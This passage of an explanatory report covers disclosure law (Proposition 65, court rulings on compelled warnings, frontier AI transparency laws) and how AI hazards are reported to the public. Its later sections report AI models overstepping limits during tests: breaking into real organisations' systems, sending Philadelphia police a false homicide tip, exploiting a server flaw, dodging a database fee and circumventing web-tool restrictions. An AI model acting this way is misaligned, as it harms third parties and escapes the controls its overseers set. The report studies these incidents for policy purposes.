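Cases like these support the critics' complaints about waste and trivial risks, but they don't show that the law does more harm than good. The same kind of lawsuit has also got lead removed from candy, jewelry and ceramics. Polsky and Schwarzman call their article "inherently and intentionally lopsided" because it leaves out the law's drawbacks. Totals of legal fees are also incomplete, since they don't count the exposures that companies prevented. As of 2020, nobody had compared the law's full costs with its full benefits.

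### What changed for people living near a plant

Almost all of this evidence concerns products. For people exposed without using a product, such as a factory's neighbors, the best evidence comes from lawsuits over air pollution. Plaintiffs sued lead smelters, foundries and battery plants that had not warned people living downwind, and many of the companies agreed to cut their emissions. Michael Freund, a lawyer who brought such cases, estimates that settlements between 1993 and 1997 eliminated hundreds of thousands of exposures to lead. Freund had an interest in the outcome, but the settlements required specific changes at named plants, and those changes are easier to link to the law than a national trend would be. He also says all the companies in these cases had permits for what they were doing.

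Later cases dealt with diesel exhaust, which accounts for about 70 percent of the cancer risk from toxic air pollution in California. Grocery chains agreed to limit truck idling at their distribution centers and to replace some of the trucks with vehicles that used cleaner fuel. In 2011 port operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach agreed to switch cranes and other equipment to electricity.

Some evidence also comes from statewide data. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare California with the country between 1986 and 1996. Releases of chemicals on the Proposition 65 list fell considerably more in California than nationwide, but releases of other chemicals did not. If the state's businesses had been getting cleaner in general, both groups should have fallen faster there. Polsky and Schwarzman overstate this result when they treat it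 as proof that the law deters pollution, because California's other rules may also have concentrated on chemicals that cause cancer. The comparison is still better evidence than a fall in total releases, and it concerns the air that neighbors breathe.

None of these results required residents to read or understand anything. A company that expects to lose customers over a warning, or to be sued for omitting one, has a reason to remove the chemical even if people would have learned very little from the warning. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of disclosure laws, similarly finds that legal pressure works better than persuasion or market forces.

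The effect on companies may still depend partly on how readers react. If a label would cost a manufacturer $400,000 a year in lost profit and a safer ingredient would cost $300,000, the company would change the ingredient. If shoppers became so used to labels that the lost profit fell to $100,000, it would print the label and keep the chemical. Overwarning could therefore weaken the law's influence on products as well as its value to readers, although businesses that gave no warning could still be sued.

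If a plant cuts its emissions to avoid having to give a Proposition 65 warning, its neighbors may become safer without ever finding out what they had been breathing.

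## 2018 to 2026: when courts treat a required warning as misleading

A business that doesn't want to print a Proposition 65 warning can remove the chemical or prove that the exposure is low. It can also ask a federal court to block the warning as a violation of its freedom of speech. Business groups have won several such cases since 2018. Courts have since accepted similar arguments against a chemical label in New Mexico, a food warning in Texas and parts of California's climate reporting.

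### Three tests for a forced statement

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A required statement is easier or harder to defend depending on which test a court applies:

- *Zauderer review* is the easiest to pass. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech. The requirement must bear a reasonable relation to a substantial public interest, such as health, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.
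- *Intermediate scrutiny* covers other commercial speech. The requirement must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Strict scrutiny* generally covers noncommercial speech. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws survive.

The first test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The justices held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial." They did not define that phrase, but for decades it caused little trouble for ordinary warnings.

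In 2018 the Supreme Court read *Zauderer*'s phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial" more narrowly. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including some that opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. Companies could then argue that a disputed cancer risk was controversial too.

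### Acrylamide

Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods, and also occurs in coffee. Under Proposition 65, food companies had to warn that acrylamide was known to the state to cause cancer. EPA, the U.S. National Toxicology Program and the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had all classified it as some level of carcinogen. The National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies all concluded that it did not cause cancer.

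In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a preliminary order against enforcing the warning. The court summarized its reasons in a later opinion on a weedkiller, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). It had found that "known" has a complex legal meaning under Proposition 65 that shoppers would not guess from a label, and that the warning took one side in an unresolved debate about whether eating foods that contain acrylamide raises the risk of cancer.

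Some of that disagreement may come from the difference between hazard and risk. IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer at all, while a shopper wants to know whether the amount in a bag of chips matters. In May 2025 a federal district court in California ruled for the business group that had sued, and the court permanently barred enforcement of the cancer warning for acrylamide in food.

### Glyphosate

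The scientific bodies were less evenly divided over glyphosate, the main ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 seventeen scientists meeting at IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans." They found limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. EPA and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea had concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer in people.

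California's scientists had also twice evaluated glyphosate in drinking water and found it unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. But IARC's finding required the state to list glyphosate, so officials added it in 2017 without making a new judgment. Farm groups and Monsanto, Roundup's maker, sued. They said they had to choose between giving a warning they believed was false and bearing the cost of proving in court that exposures were low.

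A federal judge blocked the warning temporarily in 2018 and permanently in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in 2023. By then California had defended five versions of the warning.

| What the warning would have stated | Why the courts rejected it |
|---|---|
| Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Readers would take "known" in its everyday sense |
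| California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | It gave the same message in other words, and a link to a website did not correct it |
| The same, plus IARC's finding and EPA's "tentative" disagreement | It implied that the evidence was balanced, or favored a link to cancer |
| "Known to cause cancer" because of IARC's finding, with IARC's evidence and EPA's opposite conclusion | It still used "known" and took one side |
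| IARC's finding, EPA's opposite conclusion, a note that other authorities had reached similar conclusions to EPA, and advice on what affects "your potential risk" | It understated how many regulators disagreed with IARC, and no agency had found a risk |

Most of these sentences were literally true. California did "know" that glyphosate causes cancer, as its law defines the word. But the judges considered how an ordinary shopper would read the whole text, and the shopper would probably conclude that the product was unsafe. The state had also weakened its own case when the attorney general at first refused the trial judge's suggestion to add context about the scientific debate, because it would "dilute" the warning.

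The fifth version, which the state adopted in 2022, is harder to call misleading. Judge Schroeder, who dissented, counted five accurate sentences and wanted the trial court to consider them first. The majority fairly objected to the word "risk", since IARC had identified only a hazard. But California could have changed that word and named the regulators that disagreed with IARC. The majority saw no point in sending the case back because the scientific debate would remain however the state described it. On that reasoning, a warning about glyphosate might never qualify for the easier test through better wording.

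The warning also failed intermediate scrutiny. The majority held that telling shoppers about a risk no regulator had confirmed did not directly protect their health, and that California could instead publish its views on its website or pay for advertisements.

Two earlier cases about mobile phones show what kind of required notice courts would allow. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require shops to give customers a notice about radio-frequency radiation, containing information that federal regulators already made manufacturers put in their manuals. San Francisco had lost in 2012 over a fact sheet that cited the World Health Organization's classification of such radiation as a possible carcinogen. The fact sheet was mostly true, but the courts thought it gave the impression that phones were dangerous and unregulated.

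### A flask and a list of ingredients

New Mexico tried a label with almost no words, a drawing of a laboratory flask with "PFAS" inside it (Beveridge & Diamond, *New Mexico Enacts Sweeping PFAS Labeling Obligation*, 2026). From January 2027, the label was to appear on products that contain intentionally added PFAS, which are long-lasting synthetic chemicals.

Manufacturers sued in July 2026. *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), argues that the flask on the label suggests danger even where a product poses none. The state replied that the label merely disclosed an ingredient. On September 16 a federal judge temporarily blocked the label requirement. According to *New Mexico Issues Final PFAS Rule* (2026), a notice from ILMA, a trade group for lubricant makers, the judge reasoned that a "consumer awareness"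 label was less closely connected to the state's goal of protecting health than a warning would be.

Under that reasoning, a court may reject a state's warning because experts dispute the danger, or a neutral label because it doesn't warn anyone. New Mexico might have done better with a plain sentence such as "contains PFAS," since the manufacturers objected so strongly to the picture, but a court could still ask how that sentence protects health.

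In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Texas law's requirement for a warning on foods with any of 44 ingredients, finding it neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, according to DLA Piper (2026). The judge blocked it even though the warning attributed its claim to foreign authorities. Hogan Lovells' *Court temporarily blocks enforcement of Texas SB 25's warning label requirement* reproduces the text, which said an authority in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom did not recommend the ingredient for human consumption. Texas is outside the Ninth Circuit, so the trend isn't confined to the western states.

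### California's climate laws

The Ninth Circuit was more favorable to reports of measured or calculated quantities when it ruled on two California climate laws on November 9, 2026. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

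Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the three groups of emissions in SB 253. *Scope 1* emissions come from sources a company owns or controls, such as furnaces. *Scope 2* emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys. *Scope 3* emissions are other indirect emissions, such as those from its suppliers and from customers using its products.

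| Required disclosure | Test the court applied | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Intermediate scrutiny | May proceed |
| Scope 3 emissions | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Treated as noncommercial speech | Likely unconstitutional |

The majority allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting because companies would report facts about their own operations that matter to investors, without having to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges' comparison of emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets." Scope 3 figures are quantities too, but they concern the conduct of other businesses and households, and the majority found their connection to investment decisions too weak. The majority objected to the financial-risk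 reports because they would require "subjective ideological assessments."

The trial judge had called the emissions figures purely factual and uncontroversial, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*. The appeals court did not decide whether that was right, because it thought the figures would pass the harder intermediate test anyway. It relied partly on studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting of Scopes 1 and 2, which makes evidence about the effect of disclosure legally important. A company challenging a similar law could cite the Toxics Release Inventory, where researchers struggled to separate the effect of publication from that of other rules.

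The ruling is provisional and decides only who is likely to win. One judge dissented in part. The district court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the requirement to report direct emissions could end as well.

### xAI's challenge

The Ninth Circuit also has a case about AI. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train systems available in the state. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. Its main arguments are that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

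In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law on July 22 (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP, a policy group that also supports the law, expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

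The climate ruling should help California in one respect, because a training-data summary describes what the company itself did and doesn't require it to call its product dangerous. The trade-secret claim is a separate problem, and EPCRA reduced a similar one by letting companies withhold a chemical's name under certain conditions. LawAI, a research institute, thinks the decision may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws, which could include those on safety.

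### Reporting a fact or declaring a danger

The cases support a distinction between reporting what happened and declaring that something is dangerous. Suppose the coatings plant spills 600 pounds of isocyanate. A law could require it to report the chemical, the amount and the time, which are facts about its own operations. If the law also required the plant to announce that the spill had put its neighbors at risk of asthma, the plant could dispute that enough isocyanate had reached their homes to create that risk. None of these courts ruled on an accident report, but their reasoning favors the requirement to report the facts of the spill.

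Some disclosures fall between the two. A worst-case distance in a risk management plan is calculated for the company's own tank, but the accident is hypothetical. Companies could dispute the assumptions, although a formula set in advance leaves them less to dispute than an open-ended question about risk does.

The decisions on acrylamide and glyphosate cover only warnings for those chemicals, and they left Proposition 65 in place. A benzene warning is much safer from this challenge because scientists agree that benzene causes leukemia. The most vulnerable warnings are probably those that rest on IARC's judgment when other major agencies disagree.

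Notices meant for people who are exposed to a hazard but don't use the product may face a further legal problem. Courts treat many required statements as commercial speech because the statements help people decide whether to buy or invest. A plant's neighbors are doing neither, so a company might argue that a notice written only for them is noncommercial and must pass the strictest test. That would be perverse, since neighbors can't protect themselves by declining to buy. A public report that investors and customers also use, like the Toxics Release Inventory, would be easier to defend.

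### When experts disagree

The main objection to these rulings is that they leave the public unwarned when experts disagree. Scientists often disagree when a danger first comes to light, and people exposed in the meantime can't undo the exposure. Companies can also pay for research that prolongs the doubt, and Judge Schroeder cited the tobacco industry's history of doing so. She also pointed out that every product warning conflicts with a manufacturer's wish to sell more, so a company's disagreement with a warning is poor evidence that the warning is controversial.

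The majority accepted that manufactured doubt could be a problem but saw no sign of it in the glyphosate case. The number of regulators that disagreed with IARC supports that view. But in 2022 the same court had thrown out part of EPA's finding on glyphosate for lack of substantial evidence. The majority thought this made little difference, in part because EPA stood by its conclusion and planned to explain it better.

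There is a good case against requiring warnings when the evidence of danger is weak. A cancer warning that most regulators consider false could lead a farmer to switch to a more harmful weedkiller, and it would add to an excess of warnings. Acrylamide is different, because respected bodies disagreed about it and a warning would have told shoppers about a real dispute.

California can still warn people itself, as the majority suggested, but a government website is a poor substitute for a notice that reaches them. Hardly anyone in the 2012 New York survey had visited the Toxics Release Inventory's website. Requiring companies to publish figures partly helps, since journalists and researchers can interpret them without the company's agreement. But the bare numbers that are easiest to defend in court are among the hardest for the public to use. Residents who saw release figures in focus groups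 wanted to know what to compare them with.

These limits come from the American Constitution and don't bind other countries, though some have free-speech rules of their own. In 1995 Canada's Supreme Court struck down required cigarette warnings that did not name the government as their source. In 2007 it upheld larger warnings under rules that let tobacco companies attribute them to the health ministry.

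## 2025 and 2026: what the public is told about frontier AI hazards

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The documents these laws require mostly concern a company's own conduct, as do the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require. The public can read developers' safety plans and their accounts of how they tested a model. Accident reports go to officials, and neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to tell the people affected.

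### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It concerns *catastrophic risks*, those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish two documents. The first is a *framework* that describes the capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, its precautions and its internal rules. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The second is a transparency report on each new frontier model, which summarizes the developer's risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a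 focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that a company can include this report in a *system card*, the long technical document that developers already release with a new model.

Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

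Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also helped during the Garden Grove evacuation. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to do so, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

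The act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a reporter can't get them by request, according to the legislative summary that Sidley reproduces. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). From 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but only in anonymous and combined form. Large developers also send Cal OES confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including some that no customer has used.

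Members of the public can report an incident to Cal OES, but they would have to know that an AI model was responsible, which may be hard to tell from an unusual entry in a server log.

The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Stealing a model, tampering with it, or losing control of it counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a risk more likely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin,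 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A test based on injuries suits an exploding tank better than a computer break-in, which can do great damage without physically hurting anyone.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk says an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI notes that it also gives private citizens no right to sue.

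In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to meet that duty. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

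| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What anyone can read | Framework; report on each new model | Framework; transparency reports | Summaries, where necessary to deal with systemic risks |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | State office | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
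| Duty to tell the people affected | None | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In use since 2025 |

New York gives developers much less time to report than California does, but the period can start later. California's period starts when an incident is discovered. In New York, the developer must first determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigated for 14 days before reaching that conclusion could report on day 17 and meet New York's deadline but miss California's.

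The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a single national standard. Large developers would have to publish a framework, and a new under secretary of commerce would receive their incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, also lists independent audits and model cards among the bill's provisions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay, notes that the bill would displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that employees could report incidents in confidence but would have no protection from being fired for it.

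The bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and was still there in early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate House bill described by PYMNTS would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

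### What developers choose to publish

Companies published system cards and safety frameworks before any law required them. They still decide how much detail to include and whether to announce incidents that fall outside the legal definitions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, releases a system card with each model and a broader risk report every three to six months. In 2026 it began publishing more separate reports on how its models had behaved.

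One of these, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how easily a developer can miss an incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The search overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, but it could not have told the fourth victim for about seven months because it didn't know about the break-in.

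Other companies have been less forthcoming. In May 2026 Google's Gemini guessed login details during a test and got into the websites of three real companies. Google announced this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to press reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google said the model had stopped each time.

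The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this might break SB 53. The accusation is not a finding by a regulator, but it shows that outsiders can use a published framework to compare what a company promised with what it later released.

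The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about building and releasing their models. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may reflect new and harder criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and what happened once people were using their models. The last of these matters most to people who do not use a model but could be harmed by it, because its training data would not show whether it had harmed them.

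There seems to be no survey of who reads system cards, so the number of readers outside the industry is unknown. Most known readers are intermediaries, such as the Midas Project, technology reporters and other researchers. A hospital patient worried about a cyberattack would have little reason to read a technical document about a model the hospital doesn't use.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

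During an automated test, Claude sent the police a false tip through a web form, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic was having the model invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive," but these instructions did not rule out sending a form. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police received the tip as a statement from a witness.

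The notification email went to spam, and the police say they never forwarded the tip to investigators. Anthropic came across it on September 28 while reviewing old transcripts, and shut down the test that day. The police say the company told them on October 7. A note in Anthropic's own report gives October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete." Using the police's date, the delay breaks down as follows:

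July 18 to September 28, before Anthropic noticed: 72 days

September 28 to October 7, before it told the police: 9 days

Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A shorter reporting deadline would have helped little, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for almost nine-tenths of the 81 days. The remaining nine days are within California's 15-day limit, and a company still completing its review could argue that New York's 72-hour period had not begun. A false tip that hurt nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident in either state anyway.

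The nine-day delay is still hard to defend. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) observes that Anthropic knew enough on September 28 to stop the test. Anthropic could have sent the police a two-line warning that day and the full analysis later. Any detectives following up the tip could have lost more than a week on it.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described the tip along with other cases. In one, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. In another, it obtained an access token and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. According to press reports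 collected by Novaknown, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and the department processed none of them.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police issued their own press release the same day. The police did not say which murder the tip concerned, so a victim's family could not tell from the announcements whether it was about their case.

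*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the report also left out how many incidents Anthropic had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed and how often the behavior occurred. Without those numbers, a reader can't judge Anthropic's claim that the cases had "minimal real-world impact." The review was unfinished. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

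Anthropic changed its conduct by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring would catch such behavior.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published full details of two other discoveries by one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so describing them put nobody's data at risk.

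The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use, and the public first heard about them from the government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." A second statement that day, from the NSA and two other federal bodies, found no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off, though neither gave the public any idea how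 far off it is.

Other people who knew more added to the confusion. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions of the first two days. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible." Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed he had been briefed and called the matter urgent. He advised people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common ways to protect data online. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

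On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the two companies responsible. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings did not affect the federal post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

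They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and did not say exactly when they had made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how long the public waited or whether the wait was reasonable. In Philadelphia, by contrast, outsiders could measure the delay because the police supplied the dates.

The notice gave some help to organizations that run their own systems, which could list where they rely on older cryptography and begin replacing it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. But an organization with limited staff would want to know which systems to fix first, and that depends on which algorithms are weak.

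Households can do very little beyond installing updates and asking their bank about its plans, because they can't replace the bank's encryption. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. Changing the encryption later would not protect medical records or private messages that someone has already copied.

The case for withholding the methods is strong, since an attacker could use them before most systems had changed. There is a weaker but still reasonable case for hiding the algorithms' names, because rival laboratories would then know where to search if the names were public, and the companies warned that American labs were not the only ones doing this research. But Prince had already pointed the public toward the most likely candidates, so much of the benefit of hiding the names may have been lost.

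Silence also caused confusion and fear. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described how people speculated in the absence of information. Some feared that RSA was completely broken, or that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Part of the confusion came from a separate Anthropic paper on possible weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Readers could easily have concluded that the replacement for RSA was faulty too, and the companies had to explain in their statement that the findings were unrelated. The officials and companies could have prevented some of this confusion on December 2, without helping an attacker, by making that distinction and giving ordinary people brief advice.

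Bitcoin traders also had to guess whether the findings affected the currency. Bitcoin owners authorize payments with signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies did not say whether their findings affected that mathematics. Bitcoin's price rose about 3 percent after the joint statement, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

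## Applying the chemical record to notices about AI

The cryptography announcements of December 2026 warned households of a danger but gave them almost nothing to do about it. Neighbors of chemical plants have often been in the same position, so their experience may help in designing notices about AI. A few writers have compared AI with chemical hazards, but none seems to have worked out how lessons from EPCRA, risk management plans and Proposition 65 would apply to frontier models.

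### What earlier comparisons concluded

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an online essay, makes the closest comparison. It begins with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" of the title. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found signs that these chemicals harmed rats, but the company suppressed the evidence and the public learned of the danger decades later. The essay warns that evidence held by AI companies could also stay private for years. It recommends separating the question of how large a risk is from the question of whether to accept it, as chemical regulators learned to do. It also admits that the analogy is imperfect, because AI models keep multiplying, small changes can make one much less safe, and restricting them can restrict speech.

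*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites pesticide rules as a case where regulation protected health and still let an industry thrive. But it points out that a government can confine pesticide rules to a territory, while the effects of computing cross borders. It adds that individuals cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

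*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine industries, including pesticides and nuclear power. It finds that few reporting systems both help companies learn from accidents and hold them accountable, since a company has little reason to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it. An NDTV opinion piece, *The Fragile Trust We Place In AI Safety*, likens the present risks of AI to the ignored warnings at Bhopal.

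These works contain little about how to warn people who don't use AI but are exposed to its hazards. The points below are therefore inferences from the chemical record, and nobody has tested them on notices about AI.

### Fence line, quantity, dose and escape route

A chemical plant has a fixed location, so its owner can draw a circle around it and count the people inside. A frontier model runs in data centers, but the people it endangers may live on another continent. Even for a much simpler program in 1988, nobody could have mapped beforehand the offices it would reach. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, was trying to count the machines connected to the internet. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, his program compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day, and he could not shut it off.

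Some AI hazards threaten an identifiable group of people, but the group is defined by what they rely on rather than where they live. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital records program, patients of every hospital that uses the program are exposed. The program's maker can probably list those hospitals, but most patients don't know which program holds their records.

A plant can also report quantities. The Toxics Release Inventory covers 799 listed chemicals and 33 categories, nearly all measured in pounds. AI developers have few agreed units for danger. They mostly report test results, which depend on the test, the tools the model had and how hard the testers tried. They can still count some things, such as incidents, people affected and the days that passed before anyone told those people.

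For many chemicals, regulators have set a reference dose, such as the 13 micrograms of benzene a day below which Proposition 65 requires no cancer warning. These figures are open to dispute. According to the essay on forever chemicals, different assumptions about low doses can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. For many AI hazards, a dose has no clear meaning. Someone who uses a chatbot ten hours a day is no more exposed to a cyberattack on the local hospital than a neighbor who has never used one. The idea of a dose works better for harms that build up slowly, such as those from a hiring program that keeps ranking certain applicants lower.

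The last difference matters most to a household, because people in Garden Grove could drive away, but leaving home would not help them escape a failure of the payment system. According to OEHHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Proposition 65 warnings exist to help people limit their own exposure. Few AI notices could do that, but residents can still put political pressure on the company or the government, and they can prepare, for example by storing drinking water and keeping a paper list of their medicines. Some can also choose a supplier, such as a bank that installs security fixes quickly, though hardly anyone can choose a water company.

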